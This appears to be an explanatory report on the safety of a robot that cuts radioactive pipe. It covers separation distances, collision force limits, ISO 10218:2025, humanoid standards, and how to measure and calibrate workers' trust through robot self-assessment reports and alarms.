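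In the pipe room, the door should stay locked until the arm has put down its load and stopped, because a sudden stop could leave a half-cut pipe overhead. Each worker could then take a key from a panel outside, and the arm's motors could not start until both keys were back. This would also prevent the dangerous restart after a lost radio link, and it would work even if every camera in the room failed.

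### Keeping a safe distance

Locked doors are impractical where people work near a moving robot all day. Speed and separation monitoring instead uses sensors to track how far away people are and slows or stops the robot as they approach. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes the usual arrangement of three zones: an outer zone where the robot may run at full speed, a middle zone where it slows down and an inner zone where it stops.

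The inner zone has to be large enough for the robot to stop before it and the person meet. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) explains that this protective distance applies between any moving hazardous part of the robot and any person in the shared space. It is

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z

The first term is how far the person walks, at speed v_h, while the robot reacts (T_r) and brakes (T_s). The second is how far the robot travels at speed v_r before it starts to brake, and S_s is its braking distance. C is how far a hand or arm can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, and Z is the error in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

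If nobody measures the person's speed, the formula uses 1.6 metres per second. Suppose the arm moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes in 0.3 seconds over 0.15 metres. With 0.2 metres for intrusion and 0.1 metres for measurement error, the protective distance is

S = 1.6 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.19 metres

The person's own walking accounts for more than half of it. If the arm brakes equally hard at other speeds, the distances are:

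| Robot speed | Person's travel | Robot's travel | Intrusion and error | Protective distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.40 m | 0.09 m | 0.30 m | 0.79 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.64 m | 0.25 m | 0.30 m | 1.19 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.12 m | 0.80 m | 0.30 m | 2.22 m |

Weak brakes make a much bigger difference. The pipe robot in the earlier safety filter example drove at 1 metre per second and took two seconds to stop. With the same reaction time and errors as the arm, it would need 4.8 metres of separation, because the worker could walk more than 3 metres towards it before it stopped. In a small room it would have to drive at about 0.2 metres per second, which would cut the distance to 1.2 metres.

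*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Based Mobile* (2026) instead proposes fixed speed limits for a mobile robot of 1 metre per second within 2 metres of a person and 0.5 metres per second within 1 metre. Fixed limits are easy to check, but these would be unsafe for the pipe robot because its brakes are weak. The slides also require the robot to stay further from people than its braking distance, which is not enough if a person is walking towards it.

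Optimistic inputs can make the distance far too short. For an arm that stops from 5 metres per second in a tenth of a second, *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates 0.236 metres, before allowing for intrusion and the error in the person's position. It assumes a braking distance of 0.05 metres, but steady braking would take 0.25 metres, which nearly doubles the result. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) calculates about 0.8 metres for a small arm but measures it from the robot's base. If the arm were stretched half a metre towards the worker, only 0.3 metres would remain between them.

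The formula also assumes that people walk. If a worker ran at 3 metres per second, the distance would rise from 1.19 metres to 1.75. The formula does not cover objects the robot drops, so the team would have to allow separately for a pipe that falls and rolls.

### Limiting the force of a collision

Designers who use power and force limiting accept that the robot may touch someone and try to keep the contact below the level that hurts. The risk of injury depends largely on whether the body part can move away. It can in transient contact, a brief impact in which the robot's arm knocks a hand aside, but not in quasi-static contact, or clamping, in which the arm traps the hand against something solid.

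ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them that represents soft tissue. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, work through the resulting speed limit. When the tissue is most compressed, it has absorbed an energy of ½μv², and a spring under force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within F_max:

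v_max = F_max / √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m_R + 1/m_H

Here k is the stiffness of the tissue, and m_H and m_R are the effective masses of the body part and the robot. The specification's estimate of m_R is half the mass of the arm's moving parts, plus the mass of its load.

Suppose the pipe robot's arm is empty and has 20 kilograms of moving parts, so m_R is 10 kilograms. For a hand, the specification gives a mass of 0.6 kilograms, a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre and a limit of 280 newtons for brief contact, or half that for clamping. The permitted speed then depends heavily on what the team assumes about the hand:

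| Assumption | Force limit | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| The hand can move away | 280 N | 1.36 m/s |
| The hand is trapped, but only briefly | 280 N | 0.32 m/s |
| The hand is trapped and the clamping limit applies | 140 N | 0.16 m/s |

The calculation for the trapped hand treats m_H as infinite, as Zanella and colleagues recommend. A 15-kilogram pipe in the gripper would barely change the first speed but would reduce the second to 0.20 metres per second.

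The specification is unclear about the middle row. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, found that the specification defines clamping in one place by whether the person can move away, and in another also by how long the contact lasts. Many collaborative robots back off as soon as they detect a collision, so a trapped hand may receive only a short blow, which doesn't fully fit either definition.

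They also tested four commercial arms against a force-measuring device. At the speeds the formula allowed for a trapped hand under the brief-contact limit of 280 newtons, the arms exerted between 228 and 427 newtons. For contact with the back, the formula mostly overestimated the force and would have slowed the robots needlessly. Measuring the force directly is safer but slow. Kirschner and colleagues estimate that checking three contact points for two body parts takes more than five hours, and the checks would have to be repeated whenever the work cell changed.

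Even an accurate force limit would not make the pipe robot's blade safe, because a small contact area concentrates the force. The specification says to avoid sharp contact altogether. Workers near the arm would need the blade covered or stopped, and they could still cut themselves on the end of a pipe.

### Where the pain limits come from

The force limits come largely from a study at the University of Mainz in which researchers pressed slowly on 29 parts of the body in 100 healthy adults until the pressure began to hurt. The specification allows at least twice as much force for contacts shorter than half a second, because tissue tolerates brief loads better.

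Han, Park and colleagues (2024) later tested impacts directly in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*. They swung a pendulum into the upper arms and thighs of 37 men, raising the speed until each man reported pain. The force peaked after an average of 0.03 to 0.04 seconds. A narrow edge typically hurt at a lower force than a wide cylinder, so a single force limit for each body part may not suit robots of different shapes. Two impacts reddened the skin, but none caused bruises.

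Han and colleagues derive possible limits from the third quartile of the men's pain thresholds. At that force, three-quarters of the men would have felt pain, so a limit set there would reduce pain without preventing it. All the men were between 19 and 32, so the results are a weak guide for older workers or women. The researchers also left out hands because of the risk of fractures, although people put their hands near a gripper more often than any other body part.

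Researchers also disagree about whether pain is the right measure. Park, Han and colleagues (2019) tested 90 men at 15 points on the body in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*. They assume that pain begins before mild injury, which would make pain limits cautious. Kirschner and colleagues object that pain thresholds don't indicate how serious an injury would be, which a risk assessment must establish. *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (2026) instead measures injury in pig tissue, including damage from shearing contact with hands and fingers. Both kinds of data would be useful to the team, since pain limits can guide everyday contact but provide little information about what happens when the robot exceeds them.

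### What ISO 10218:2025 changed

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete installation. The 2011 edition required the same reliability level, d, for all safety-related controls. The 2025 edition lists safety functions and gives each a default level, which designers can change if they carry out a more thorough risk assessment. ISHN's *Updated standard for industrial robots covers safety, offers clarification* quotes a count of more than 30 safety functions, compared with two or three in the previous American version.

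One of these functions is reduced speed, which must not exceed 0.25 metres per second. Another is a normal stop, for example at the end of a shift, which must not release the load unintentionally. This would keep the pipe robot from dropping a pipe.

The new edition also divides robots into two classes. IBF Solutions describes Class I robots as very weak and posing no significant hazard, and says their controls usually need only level b. Most industrial robots belong to Class II and must meet higher requirements. According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, the standard includes a test of the maximum force for Class I robots.

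The standard now also includes the ISO/TS 15066 rules for collaborative work. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), force limiting is now binding where designers use that method, but the pain tables are in an annex that is only informative. The unclear wording about trapped hands therefore still matters, especially since Zanella and colleagues report that the new standard keeps the methods for both kinds of contact unchanged.

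More fundamentally, designers can no longer call a robot collaborative in itself. They have to judge the whole application, including the tool, the load and the place. The same light arm might be suitable for handing someone a cardboard box but not for holding a blade.

ISO (2025) lists several hazards that Part 2 doesn't cover, including those from mobile platforms, underground or nuclear use, and radioactive loads. The pipe robot drives around a contaminated room and carries radioactive pipe, so it falls outside the standard in several ways. The team could still use the distance formula and the list of safety functions, but would need separate evidence for the hazards the standard leaves out.

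### Robots that balance

Safety standards have further gaps for humanoids. BSI, the British standards body, explains that ISO 10218 omits the risks of mobility, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and the one for service robots doesn't cover industrial workplaces. The protective distance formula also assumes that a stopped robot stays where it is, but a humanoid that loses power falls over.

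ISO is writing a standard for such robots, ISO 25785-1. By mid-2026, it had begun consultation on a committee draft. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, which takes part in the work, gives a three-year timetable starting in July 2025, so publication is unlikely before mid-2028. The draft covers self-balancing legged and wheeled robots in workplaces closed to the public. Like ISO 10218-2, it does not cover the hazards of underground or nuclear use, so it would not fully cover a humanoid in the pipe room either.

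An international standard for legged robots came out in September 2026. 吴 (2026), in *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布*, describes it as a set of performance tests for service robots, including how they cope with stairs, slopes and obstacles. It is not a safety standard, and a robot could do well on the stairs and still fall on someone when its battery fails.

China has published six national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027. *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), a Beijing Daily interview with one of the people responsible for them, gives a recommended maximum speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, about half the pace of a stroll. The standards also set a target of at least 90% success when a humanoid grasps a rigid object with one arm. A robot that just met this target would fail 1 grasp in 10, so anyone standing under the load would still need separate protection.

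A low walking speed limits the force if the robot walks into someone, but it does little to make a fall less dangerous. If a humanoid 1.6 metres tall toppled like a stiff pole, its head would reach the floor at nearly 7 metres per second, even if the robot had been standing still. People therefore need to stay beyond the robot's stopping distance and outside the area it could fall into.

### Whether learned perception may protect people

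Most of these protections depend on detecting a person, and engineers disagree about whether a trained neural network should do this. Michael Bearman, whom MarketScale identifies as chief safety officer at the warehouse robot company Vecna Robotics, argues against it in EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*. He says nobody can fully know how a trained network will behave in unusual situations, so he wants a separate safety system that follows defined rules and works even when the navigation software is wrong about the robot's surroundings.

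Bearman's article combines an argument about independence from the navigation software with one about proving reliability. If independence were enough, a separate neural network could be used. The stronger objection to such a network is that its reliability is hard to prove. Testing alone can't realistically show that a detector meets level e, and the detector might still miss a worker in a new kind of protective suit. A separate network trained on similar images could easily miss the same worker.

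The case for learned perception is that simple sensors provide too little information. A laser scanner can detect something 1.5 metres away, but it generally can't tell a worker from a trolley or a hand from a head. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* points out that designers therefore usually set one constant speed for the worst possible collision. Its system uses neural networks to locate people and lets the robot speed up when every part of their bodies is far enough away. Fewer needless stops could also improve safety, because workers have less reason to bypass a protection that rarely interrupts them.

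Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *The Rise of Human-Robot Interaction*, a vendor's column, also recommends models that detect people, and calls for protection that doesn't reduce performance. The models' processing time can limit their benefit. When the robot moves at 1 metre per second, each extra tenth of a second adds 0.26 metres to the protective distance. A network that took half a second to respond instead of a tenth would nearly double that distance, from 1.19 to 2.23 metres.

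Simple rules can also miss hazards. Bearman describes a 2018 accident in which a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent and 24 workers went to hospital, although the robot had done what its designers intended. A distance sensor would not have prevented this. Bearman recommends assessing the risks at each site before installing the robot, which would be necessary with either kind of sensor.

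Much of the disagreement is about what happens when the network misses someone. If its output can only slow the robot or stop it sooner, a miss leaves the workers with the protection they already had. If the output can let the robot move faster or come closer, a miss can remove that protection, so the network needs the same evidence as any other safety function. In the pipe room, the team could use a trained camera system to stop the arm early or alert the supervisor, but shouldn't let it unlock the door or override the workers' keys.

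## Measuring whether people trust the robot as much as it deserves

The door to the pipe room protects workers only while they keep it locked. If they come to believe the robot's arm would never move towards them, one of them may prop the door open to save time. If the supervisor believes the robot fails constantly, she may send someone in to check on jobs that are going well. Both mistakes expose people to harm, and testing the robot alone would not reveal either of them.

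Lee and See give the usual account of this problem in a 2004 review of trust in automation. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation "characterised by uncertainty and vulnerability", as quoted by McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) in *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*. Calibrated trust should match the machine's ability overall and also have good resolution, meaning that it differs between tasks as much as the machine's ability does.

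Suppose the pipe robot completes 95.5% of jobs with ordinary pipes but only 70% with heavy ones, which make up 2% of its work, so it completes 95% overall. Workers who expect 95% with any pipe are right on average, but they badly overtrust the robot with heavy pipes, which could hurt them most. A campaign to raise their trust would make that overtrust worse.

### Trust or reliance

Some philosophers object that people can rely on a machine but cannot trust it. Someone who trusts a colleague expects goodwill and can be betrayed. On this view, a robot arm can let people down, as a ladder can, but it cannot betray them because it has no intentions towards anyone.

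In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026), some participants attributed a robot's error to disobedience rather than a lack of ability. Their explanation doesn't mean the robot could disobey. The researchers measured perceived reliability instead of trust, partly because people can judge reliability without thinking of the robot as a person.

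The objection changes little about calibration, since a belief that the robot will hold a pipe steady can be too strong whatever we call it. It does affect which questions to ask. The team can check a worker's answer to "Will the arm stay still while you change the blade?" against the record, but not her answer to "Is the robot sincere?" The team should also ask separately whether she trusts the people who tested the robot and approved it for work. They can betray her trust in the full sense, and she may rely on the arm only because she trusts them.

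### What each measure captures

Questionnaires are cheap and record how much people think they trust a robot. Of the 21 studies that McKenna and colleagues analysed, 9 used only questions, 3 used only behaviour and 9 used both. People can misread the wording of a questionnaire. In pilot studies for *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), some people thought that disagreeing with "I trusted the robot" meant they had actively distrusted it, so the researchers had to add a third answer, that trust had played no part. People may also say they trust a robot because they think the researcher wants to hear it.

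People's choices show how they act when something depends on the robot. In their main experiments, Robinette and colleagues asked online participants before each of two simulated mazes whether they wanted a robot to guide them out. Some robots took a long detour or stopped in a corner with no exit. Self-reported trust fell by 53% when the robot performed badly, and it closely matched participants' choices about using the robot (φ = 0.745, where 1 is a perfect match). If half the participants had reported trust and half had chosen the robot, this correlation would mean that about one in eight gave an answer that conflicted with their choice.

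The researchers had dropped four other kinds of failure after pilot tests because people took too long to notice them. Some participants followed a robot for more than 15 minutes while it searched everywhere except where the exit was. Experiments like this therefore show how trust falls after obvious failures, since a failure that nobody notices can't lower anyone's trust, however dangerous it is.

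People may also go along with a robot they don't trust. In the lecture *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, Wagner describes a study by Booth and colleagues in which students decided whether to open a secure door for a robot. Fifteen said afterwards that they had thought the robot might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of those let it in anyway.

The natural way to measure a supervisor's trust is to record whether she takes over or leaves the robot in control. The team should count missed failures and unnecessary takeovers separately, because the total number of correct decisions can be misleading. Suppose 50 of 1,000 jobs would fail without intervention. A supervisor who never takes over is right 950 times. One who takes over 40 of the failing jobs and 100 of the good ones is right only 890 times, although she prevents 40 failures. The team also has to estimate what would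 have happened if she hadn't taken over, for example by rerunning those jobs in simulation. Even then, her choice may not reflect trust, since she may leave one robot running only because another needs her attention.

Bodily signals and eye movements could in principle track trust continuously without interrupting anyone. *Enabling and Assessing Trust when Cooperating with Robots in Disaster Response (EASIER)* (Frering, Eder and colleagues, 2022) is a plan to combine them with reaction times and self-reports in studies with rescue workers. The plan uses the same sources of data to estimate both trust and mental workload, which may be hard to separate. A worker's heart may race because she distrusts the arm, because the job is demanding or because her protective suit is hot. Until studies with trained workers show which signals distinguish these causes, the team shouldn't use them to judge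 calibration.

### Betting on a robot that has failed

Betting makes wrong answers cost money, so people have less reason to give a polite answer. Violette and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and main tests, then showed 326 people online three videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic water bottle in the trash. Before each video, participants staked $2 of their $10 payment on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence in that choice from 1 to 5. The perceived reliability score is this rating, made negative if they chose the coin, so it runs from −5 to +5.

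The first video was one of 11. It showed a plain success, one of five failures, or one of the same five failures followed immediately by a success. The other two videos always showed successes. The table gives the average change in score after the first video:

| What the first video showed | Failure only | Failure, then success |
|---|---|---|
| Slip: the gripper stays closed and pushes the bottle | −3.40 | +0.23 |
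| Lapse: the arm freezes for 15 seconds | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Mistake: it puts a marker in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Mistake: it puts a stapler in the trash | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Mistake: it puts a reusable thermos in the trash | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| No failure | – | +1.31 |

Slips and freezes reduced trust the most, and smooth movements with the wrong object reduced it the least. The evidence that the five failures differ is weak, because the result narrowly missed the researchers' threshold after they corrected for running three tests (q = 0.068 against a limit of 0.05). Misunderstanding may also explain part of the pattern, since 42% of those who saw the thermos go into the trash thought the robot had succeeded.

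If the pattern holds, people doing hazardous work alongside robots might lower their trust sharply after a harmless freeze and hardly at all after a much more dangerous mistake. Errors like the one with the thermos could include smoothly placing a contaminated pipe in the container for clean metal, or swinging an arm without hesitation towards a worker the robot hasn't recognised.

The robot's scores recovered once it succeeded, without any apology or explanation. The researchers found no significant difference between videos where the robot failed and then succeeded and videos where it only succeeded. But each average has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the study could easily have missed a one-point difference. After all three videos, 95% of participants chose the robot with a confidence of at least 3. Those whose first video had ended in failure averaged 3.88, compared with 4.58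 for the others, but they had also seen one fewer success, which may explain some of the gap. This last judgement involved no money, so the evidence for full recovery is a little weaker than the evidence for the initial drop.

A coin toss is also too easy to beat, so people who expect the robot to succeed 60% of the time and people who expect 99% should both bet on the robot. The confidence rating doesn't fully separate these two groups, because a person can be very sure that the robot beats a coin while expecting it to fail one time in four. For the pipe robot, the team could offer a choice between the robot and lotteries with a 90%, 95% or 99% chance of winning. A worker who prefers the robot to the first lottery but not to the second expects it to succeed between 90% and 95% of the time, and the team can compare that range with the robot's record.

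### Following a robot out of a smoky building

The best-known evidence of overtrust comes from a staged emergency. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had 26 people follow a robot to a meeting room. According to Wagner's slides, it guided 13 of them efficiently and took the other 13 by a roundabout route. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* reports that the poor guide, steered by a hidden researcher, went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one.

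The volunteers, mostly students, did not know there would be an emergency. While they filled in a survey behind a closed door, artificial smoke spread through the hallway and set off an alarm. When they opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through, and all 26 followed it.

Another 16 people took part in smaller tests. Some had heard an experimenter say that the robot was broken, and six saw it point towards a dark room with no visible exit. Robinette told R&D World, for *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), that 37 of the 42 participants across all the tests followed the robot, 2 waited beside it and 3 left by the marked exit. Since all 26 people in the original test followed the robot, 11 of the 16 in the smaller tests did.

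The result is striking, but the key group was small, and thirteen out of thirteen is consistent with a long-run rate as low as 75%. It is also unclear how frightened people were, since Wagner notes that they gave the emergency low scores for realism. He also notes that few noticed the exit sign. Some may have assumed that following the robot was the task they were paid $10 to do. A robot that gets lost on the way to a meeting room might still detect where the fire is, so following it to a back exit was not obviously foolish. Following it toward the dark room is harder to defend, but only six people faced that choice.

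Researchers also disagree about why people followed the robot. The Georgia Tech researchers propose that it became an authority figure under time pressure. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that danger itself may increase overtrust, partly because people shift responsibility to the robot. Low realism scores count somewhat against the second explanation. Neither explains what would happen if the robot had to compete with other people for attention.

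A later virtual experiment tested that. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), Wagner reports how many participants followed a robot that offered to lead them out:

| | Robot had made no mistake | Robot had made a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| No crowd | 75% | 60% |
| Crowd fleeing the other way | 45% | Under 12% |

Here the earlier mistake did matter, especially when other people were running in the opposite direction. If the robot only pointed the way to a second robot, at most 27% followed.

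People in a real building were again more compliant. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023), a smoke alarm surprised 112 people across several conditions, and about 95% followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit. This supports the finding that people will follow a robot guide when an alarm sounds. The overall figure doesn't show whether people still follow a robot after watching it fail, so the evidence for that more surprising part of the 2016 result still comes mainly from the original groups.

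### What the meta-analyses found

In 2011, Hancock and colleagues published the first large meta-analysis (a combined analysis of many studies) of trust in robots. Robinette and colleagues report that the strongest association it found was between trust and the robot's performance, with a correlation of 0.34. That correlation accounts for about 12% of the variation in trust. Hancock's group updated the analysis in 2021 and again grouped the influences on trust broadly into the person, the robot and the setting.

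McKenna and colleagues took up the literature from 2011 to mid-2020 and asked whether the kind of vulnerability people faced made a difference. They screened 5,309 abstracts and ended with 36 effects from 21 studies. They measured each effect by Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average trust divided by the typical spread within a group. After they removed four extreme results, the combined effect was 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.46. By type of vulnerability, the estimates were:

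| What made people vulnerable | Effect (g) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| They relied on a robot of uncertain competence | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| The robot asked for personal information | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| They could lose out in an economic game | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| They were close to a large, heavy robot | 0.13 | 0.29 |

Only the first effect is clearly different from zero, and McKenna and colleagues conclude that reliability is important for building trust. The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. A direct test found no evidence that the four types differ (p = 0.53), and many of the studies in the first row compared voices, eye movements, or a robot against a tablet, without varying the robot's reliability.

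The last row is closest to the pipe room and has the least evidence, with three effects from three studies. The researchers removed four extreme results, and two of them were for this type and strongly negative (−0.59 and −0.99). Those two came from a comparison of robots with different kinds of control, so they don't show that people distrust heavy robots, but leaving them out makes the estimate look more certain than it is.

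These effects also measure only how much trust rose or fell, not whether it came closer to matching what the robot could do. A friendlier voice that raises trust by 0.33 would be harmful if people already trusted the robot too much.

### Updating trust after each job

A simple model shows how trust might follow a robot's record. It represents a person's belief about the success rate by a Beta distribution with two numbers, a for evidence of success and b for evidence of failure, and takes the average as the level of trust:

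trust = a / (a + b)

Each success adds a weight to a, and each failure adds a weight to b. Suppose a new worker starts at Beta(2, 2), which gives a trust of 0.5. She then sees eight successes, each with a weight of 1, and one failure with a weight of 4, because failures make a bigger impression on her:

| | a | b | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| After eight successes | 10 | 2 | 0.83 |
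| After one failure | 10 | 6 | 0.63 |

The robot has succeeded in eight of nine jobs, a rate of 0.89, so her trust is well below its record. Nearly half of the gap comes from her cautious start. The rest comes from the extra weight she gives to failure. If she had given the failure the same weight as a success, her trust would be 0.77. She would need 20 more successes in a row to return to 0.83.

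More experience would not correct this. If the robot succeeds on 95% of jobs and she keeps weighting failures four times as heavily as successes, her trust will settle at about 0.83 (0.95 divided by 0.95 + 4 × 0.05). She may have good reason to be cautious, since a dropped pipe harms her more than a finished job helps her. But she would do better to estimate the failure rate accurately and then consider the harm when she decides where to stand.

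Nine jobs are also too few to judge her trust against. Eight successes in nine are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 52% to over 99%, so the team should compare her trust with the robot's record over the 60 trial jobs and all its jobs since.

The betting study doesn't fit a weight of 4. With that weight, one failure followed by two successes would lower trust from 0.5 to 0.40, but average confidence scores in the experiment ended above their starting point after every kind of failure. If those scores follow trust in the model, and people started at about 0.5, a failure must have counted for less than two successes. The basic model also ignores the order of outcomes, but recent ones may count for more. Violette and colleagues point to evidence of this recency effect and warn that trust probably wouldn't stay high if the robot kept failing. The right weights for someone who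 has seen a pipe land beside her foot are unknown.

### From volunteers to workers in danger

Most of these participants were students or people recruited online, and they spent little time with the robot. The workers in the pipe room would see it fail over months, know the procedures and risk injury. Experience could improve their calibration, or hundreds of uneventful jobs could make them careless. The two operators at the Western Australian mine were in danger when they overtrusted the stopped trucks. Such incidents show that overtrust happens at work, but not how common it is.

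Wagner argues that laboratory results may not hold in emergencies, because fear changes how people decide. His group has had mixed results when trying to confirm its simulations with physical experiments. He recommends testing many factors in simulation and then checking the most promising ones in a few realistic experiments.

The broad finding that people respond to a robot's performance probably applies to trained workers, but the effect sizes probably don't, so the team should measure trust on site. It could ask the workers to estimate the chance of success for each kind of pipe and compare their answers with the robot's record. It could also stage a failure in the clean mock-up, with the blade removed and the arm's force limited, and watch where people stand during the next job. The workers would need to agree beforehand to tests that might include surprises. Wagner warns that people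 who panic in staged emergencies can get hurt even though the danger isn't real.

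## Telling people about failures, before and after they happen

If the workers expect the robot to succeed with 95% of heavy pipes and it manages only 70%, somebody has to tell them. They can get this kind of information before a job, from an alarm during it, or from an explanation afterwards. The information should bring their expectations closer to the robot's record, which sometimes means lowering them.

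### Turning simulated jobs into a statement of confidence

In a self-assessment report, a robot tells its human partner how likely it is to succeed. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to produce these reports called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence. It considers five factors: how well the job turns out in simulation, how good the robot's planning program is, how well its model of the world matches reality, whether it is pursuing what the user wants, and how it did on similar jobs before. A weakness in one factor can undermine another. If the planning program is poor, for example, the simulated outcomes reflect the poor plan rather than the difficulty of the job. The paper gives detailed methods for only the first two factors.

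To assess the outcome, the robot simulates the job many times, and the user sets a threshold for an acceptable result. Let U be the average amount by which runs beat the threshold, counting runs that miss it as zero, and L the average amount by which runs miss it, counting the others as zero. The score depends on the ratio U/L. The published formulas, as printed, can produce only half of the intended scale. Taking the logarithm of the ratio first, which is probably what the researchers meant, gives the whole scale and simplifies to

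score = (U − L) / (U + L)

The score is −1 if every run misses the threshold and +1 if every run beats it. The robot reports the score as a label, from "very bad" to "very good" confidence.

Suppose the pipe robot has to finish a job within 10 minutes. Two sets of simulated runs might give these reports:

| Simulated runs | U | L | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% finish 2 minutes early, 20% finish 5 minutes late | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.23 | Fair |
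| 55% finish 6 minutes early, 45% finish 1 minute late | 3.3 | 0.45 | 0.76 | Very good |

The job that is more likely to run late gets the better label because the score also counts how late each job would be. This scoring may suit a delivery schedule, but a worker who hears "very good confidence" will probably not expect a failure nearly half the time. The team should report how often pipes are dropped.

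Any error in the simulation also carries over into the report. A robot with a trained policy would need a simulator or a world model to rehearse the job, and some world models overestimate success. Israelsen and colleagues therefore recommend checking reports against real results, for example with the Brier score, the average of (predicted probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

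The Brier score is not very sensitive when failures are rare. If the pipe robot succeeds on 95% of jobs, always predicting 95% gives a score of 0.0475 and always predicting 99% gives 0.0491, where lower is better. Counting failures directly makes the overconfidence easier to detect, because a robot that really succeeded on 99% of jobs would almost never fail on 10 in 200.

### Whether people act on the reports

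*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) tested such reports online with 155 people. Each participant had to get a simulated robot across a grid, and could switch at any time between driving it and letting it drive itself. Craters ended the task, and debris knocked the robot off course when it was driving itself. Participants lost bonus points for failing, for calling off a task and for each move they made by hand, so they had a reason to let the robot drive itself when it was able to get across.

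All participants did some tasks without reports. In the other tasks, some saw a report based on 100 simulations, while others saw a label chosen at random. Teams failed significantly less often with the simulation-based reports than with none. Some of that improvement probably came from people calling off difficult tasks, which they did more often when they had a report.

The researchers measured reliance from the number of moves each side made:

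control proportion = (robot's moves − person's moves) / (robot's moves + person's moves)

People did more of the driving themselves when the report was "bad" or "very bad" than when it was "fair" or better. They also tended to follow the reports even when the reports were wrong, so a mistaken "very good" could lead the supervisor in the pipe room to leave the robot alone with a pipe it is likely to drop.

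Stated trust in the robot's capability and reliability rose slightly with the simulation-based reports, but not significantly (p = 0.06 and 0.25, respectively). How well the robot drove had a large effect on both. The tests on failures treated each task as independent even though every participant did several, so the very small p-value overstates the evidence for fewer failures.

An earlier online study, which Israelsen and colleagues summarise, supports the main result. Its 255 participants approved or cancelled deliveries by a simulated robot. Those who saw reports on both the simulated outcome and the planning program completed more deliveries on average than the other groups, but their trust was only slightly higher. If people rely on a robot more for easy jobs and less for hard ones, their average trust could stay almost the same, so a small rise in trust doesn't mean the reports had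 little effect.

### Reassessing when something unexpected happens

A report made before the job can soon be out of date. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) describes a robot that keeps its simulated predictions and compares them with its actual position every second. It does this using the surprise index, which is the predicted probability of an observation at least as unlikely as the real one. If the robot expected to have driven 5 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.5, but has driven only 3.8, the index is about 0.016. When the index falls below a chosen threshold, such as 0.05, the robot simulates the rest of the job again and issues a new report.

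On a real wheeled robot, the index averaged 0.91 when the robot's model included some sandbags on its route, 0.60 when it didn't, and 0.26 when a box unexpectedly blocked the way. Checking the index took about 3 milliseconds, but in simulation each reassessment averaged 46 seconds. The pipe robot had 60 seconds' warning of its overheating shoulder motor, so a reassessment would use most of that time. This method is better suited to deciding whether to continue a long job than to preventing an accident.

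*Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) reports that, in simulation, a robot that reassessed itself along the way made more deliveries than one that assessed itself only at the start, but only when the obstacles changed during the trip. The reassessing robot's confidence also rose when obstacles disappeared. Such updates could keep people from avoiding a robot because of a problem that no longer exists.

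There is little evidence yet about how these updates affect people. In the 2024 study, Conlon himself supervised all ten demonstration runs. The robot reported "very bad confidence" when a box blocked its path, he steered it round, and it then reported "very good confidence" and finished the job. This shows that the system works, but not that it would help someone who hadn't designed it make better decisions. *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission* describes a study of 21 people with a live robot that updates its reports, but gives no results.

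### How people respond to alarms and to silence

Researchers call it compliance when a supervisor acts on an alarm, and reliance when she gets on with other work while the monitor is silent. False alarms give her a reason to respond slowly or not at all, and missed failures a reason to keep watching the cameras herself.

In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested whether misses and false alarms have separate effects on reliance and compliance. They had 32 students do a tracking task on a computer while an automated aid helped them watch for system failures. Misses appeared to reduce only reliance, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and hurt overall performance more than misses did. A plausible reason is that people notice every false alarm but may not notice a miss.

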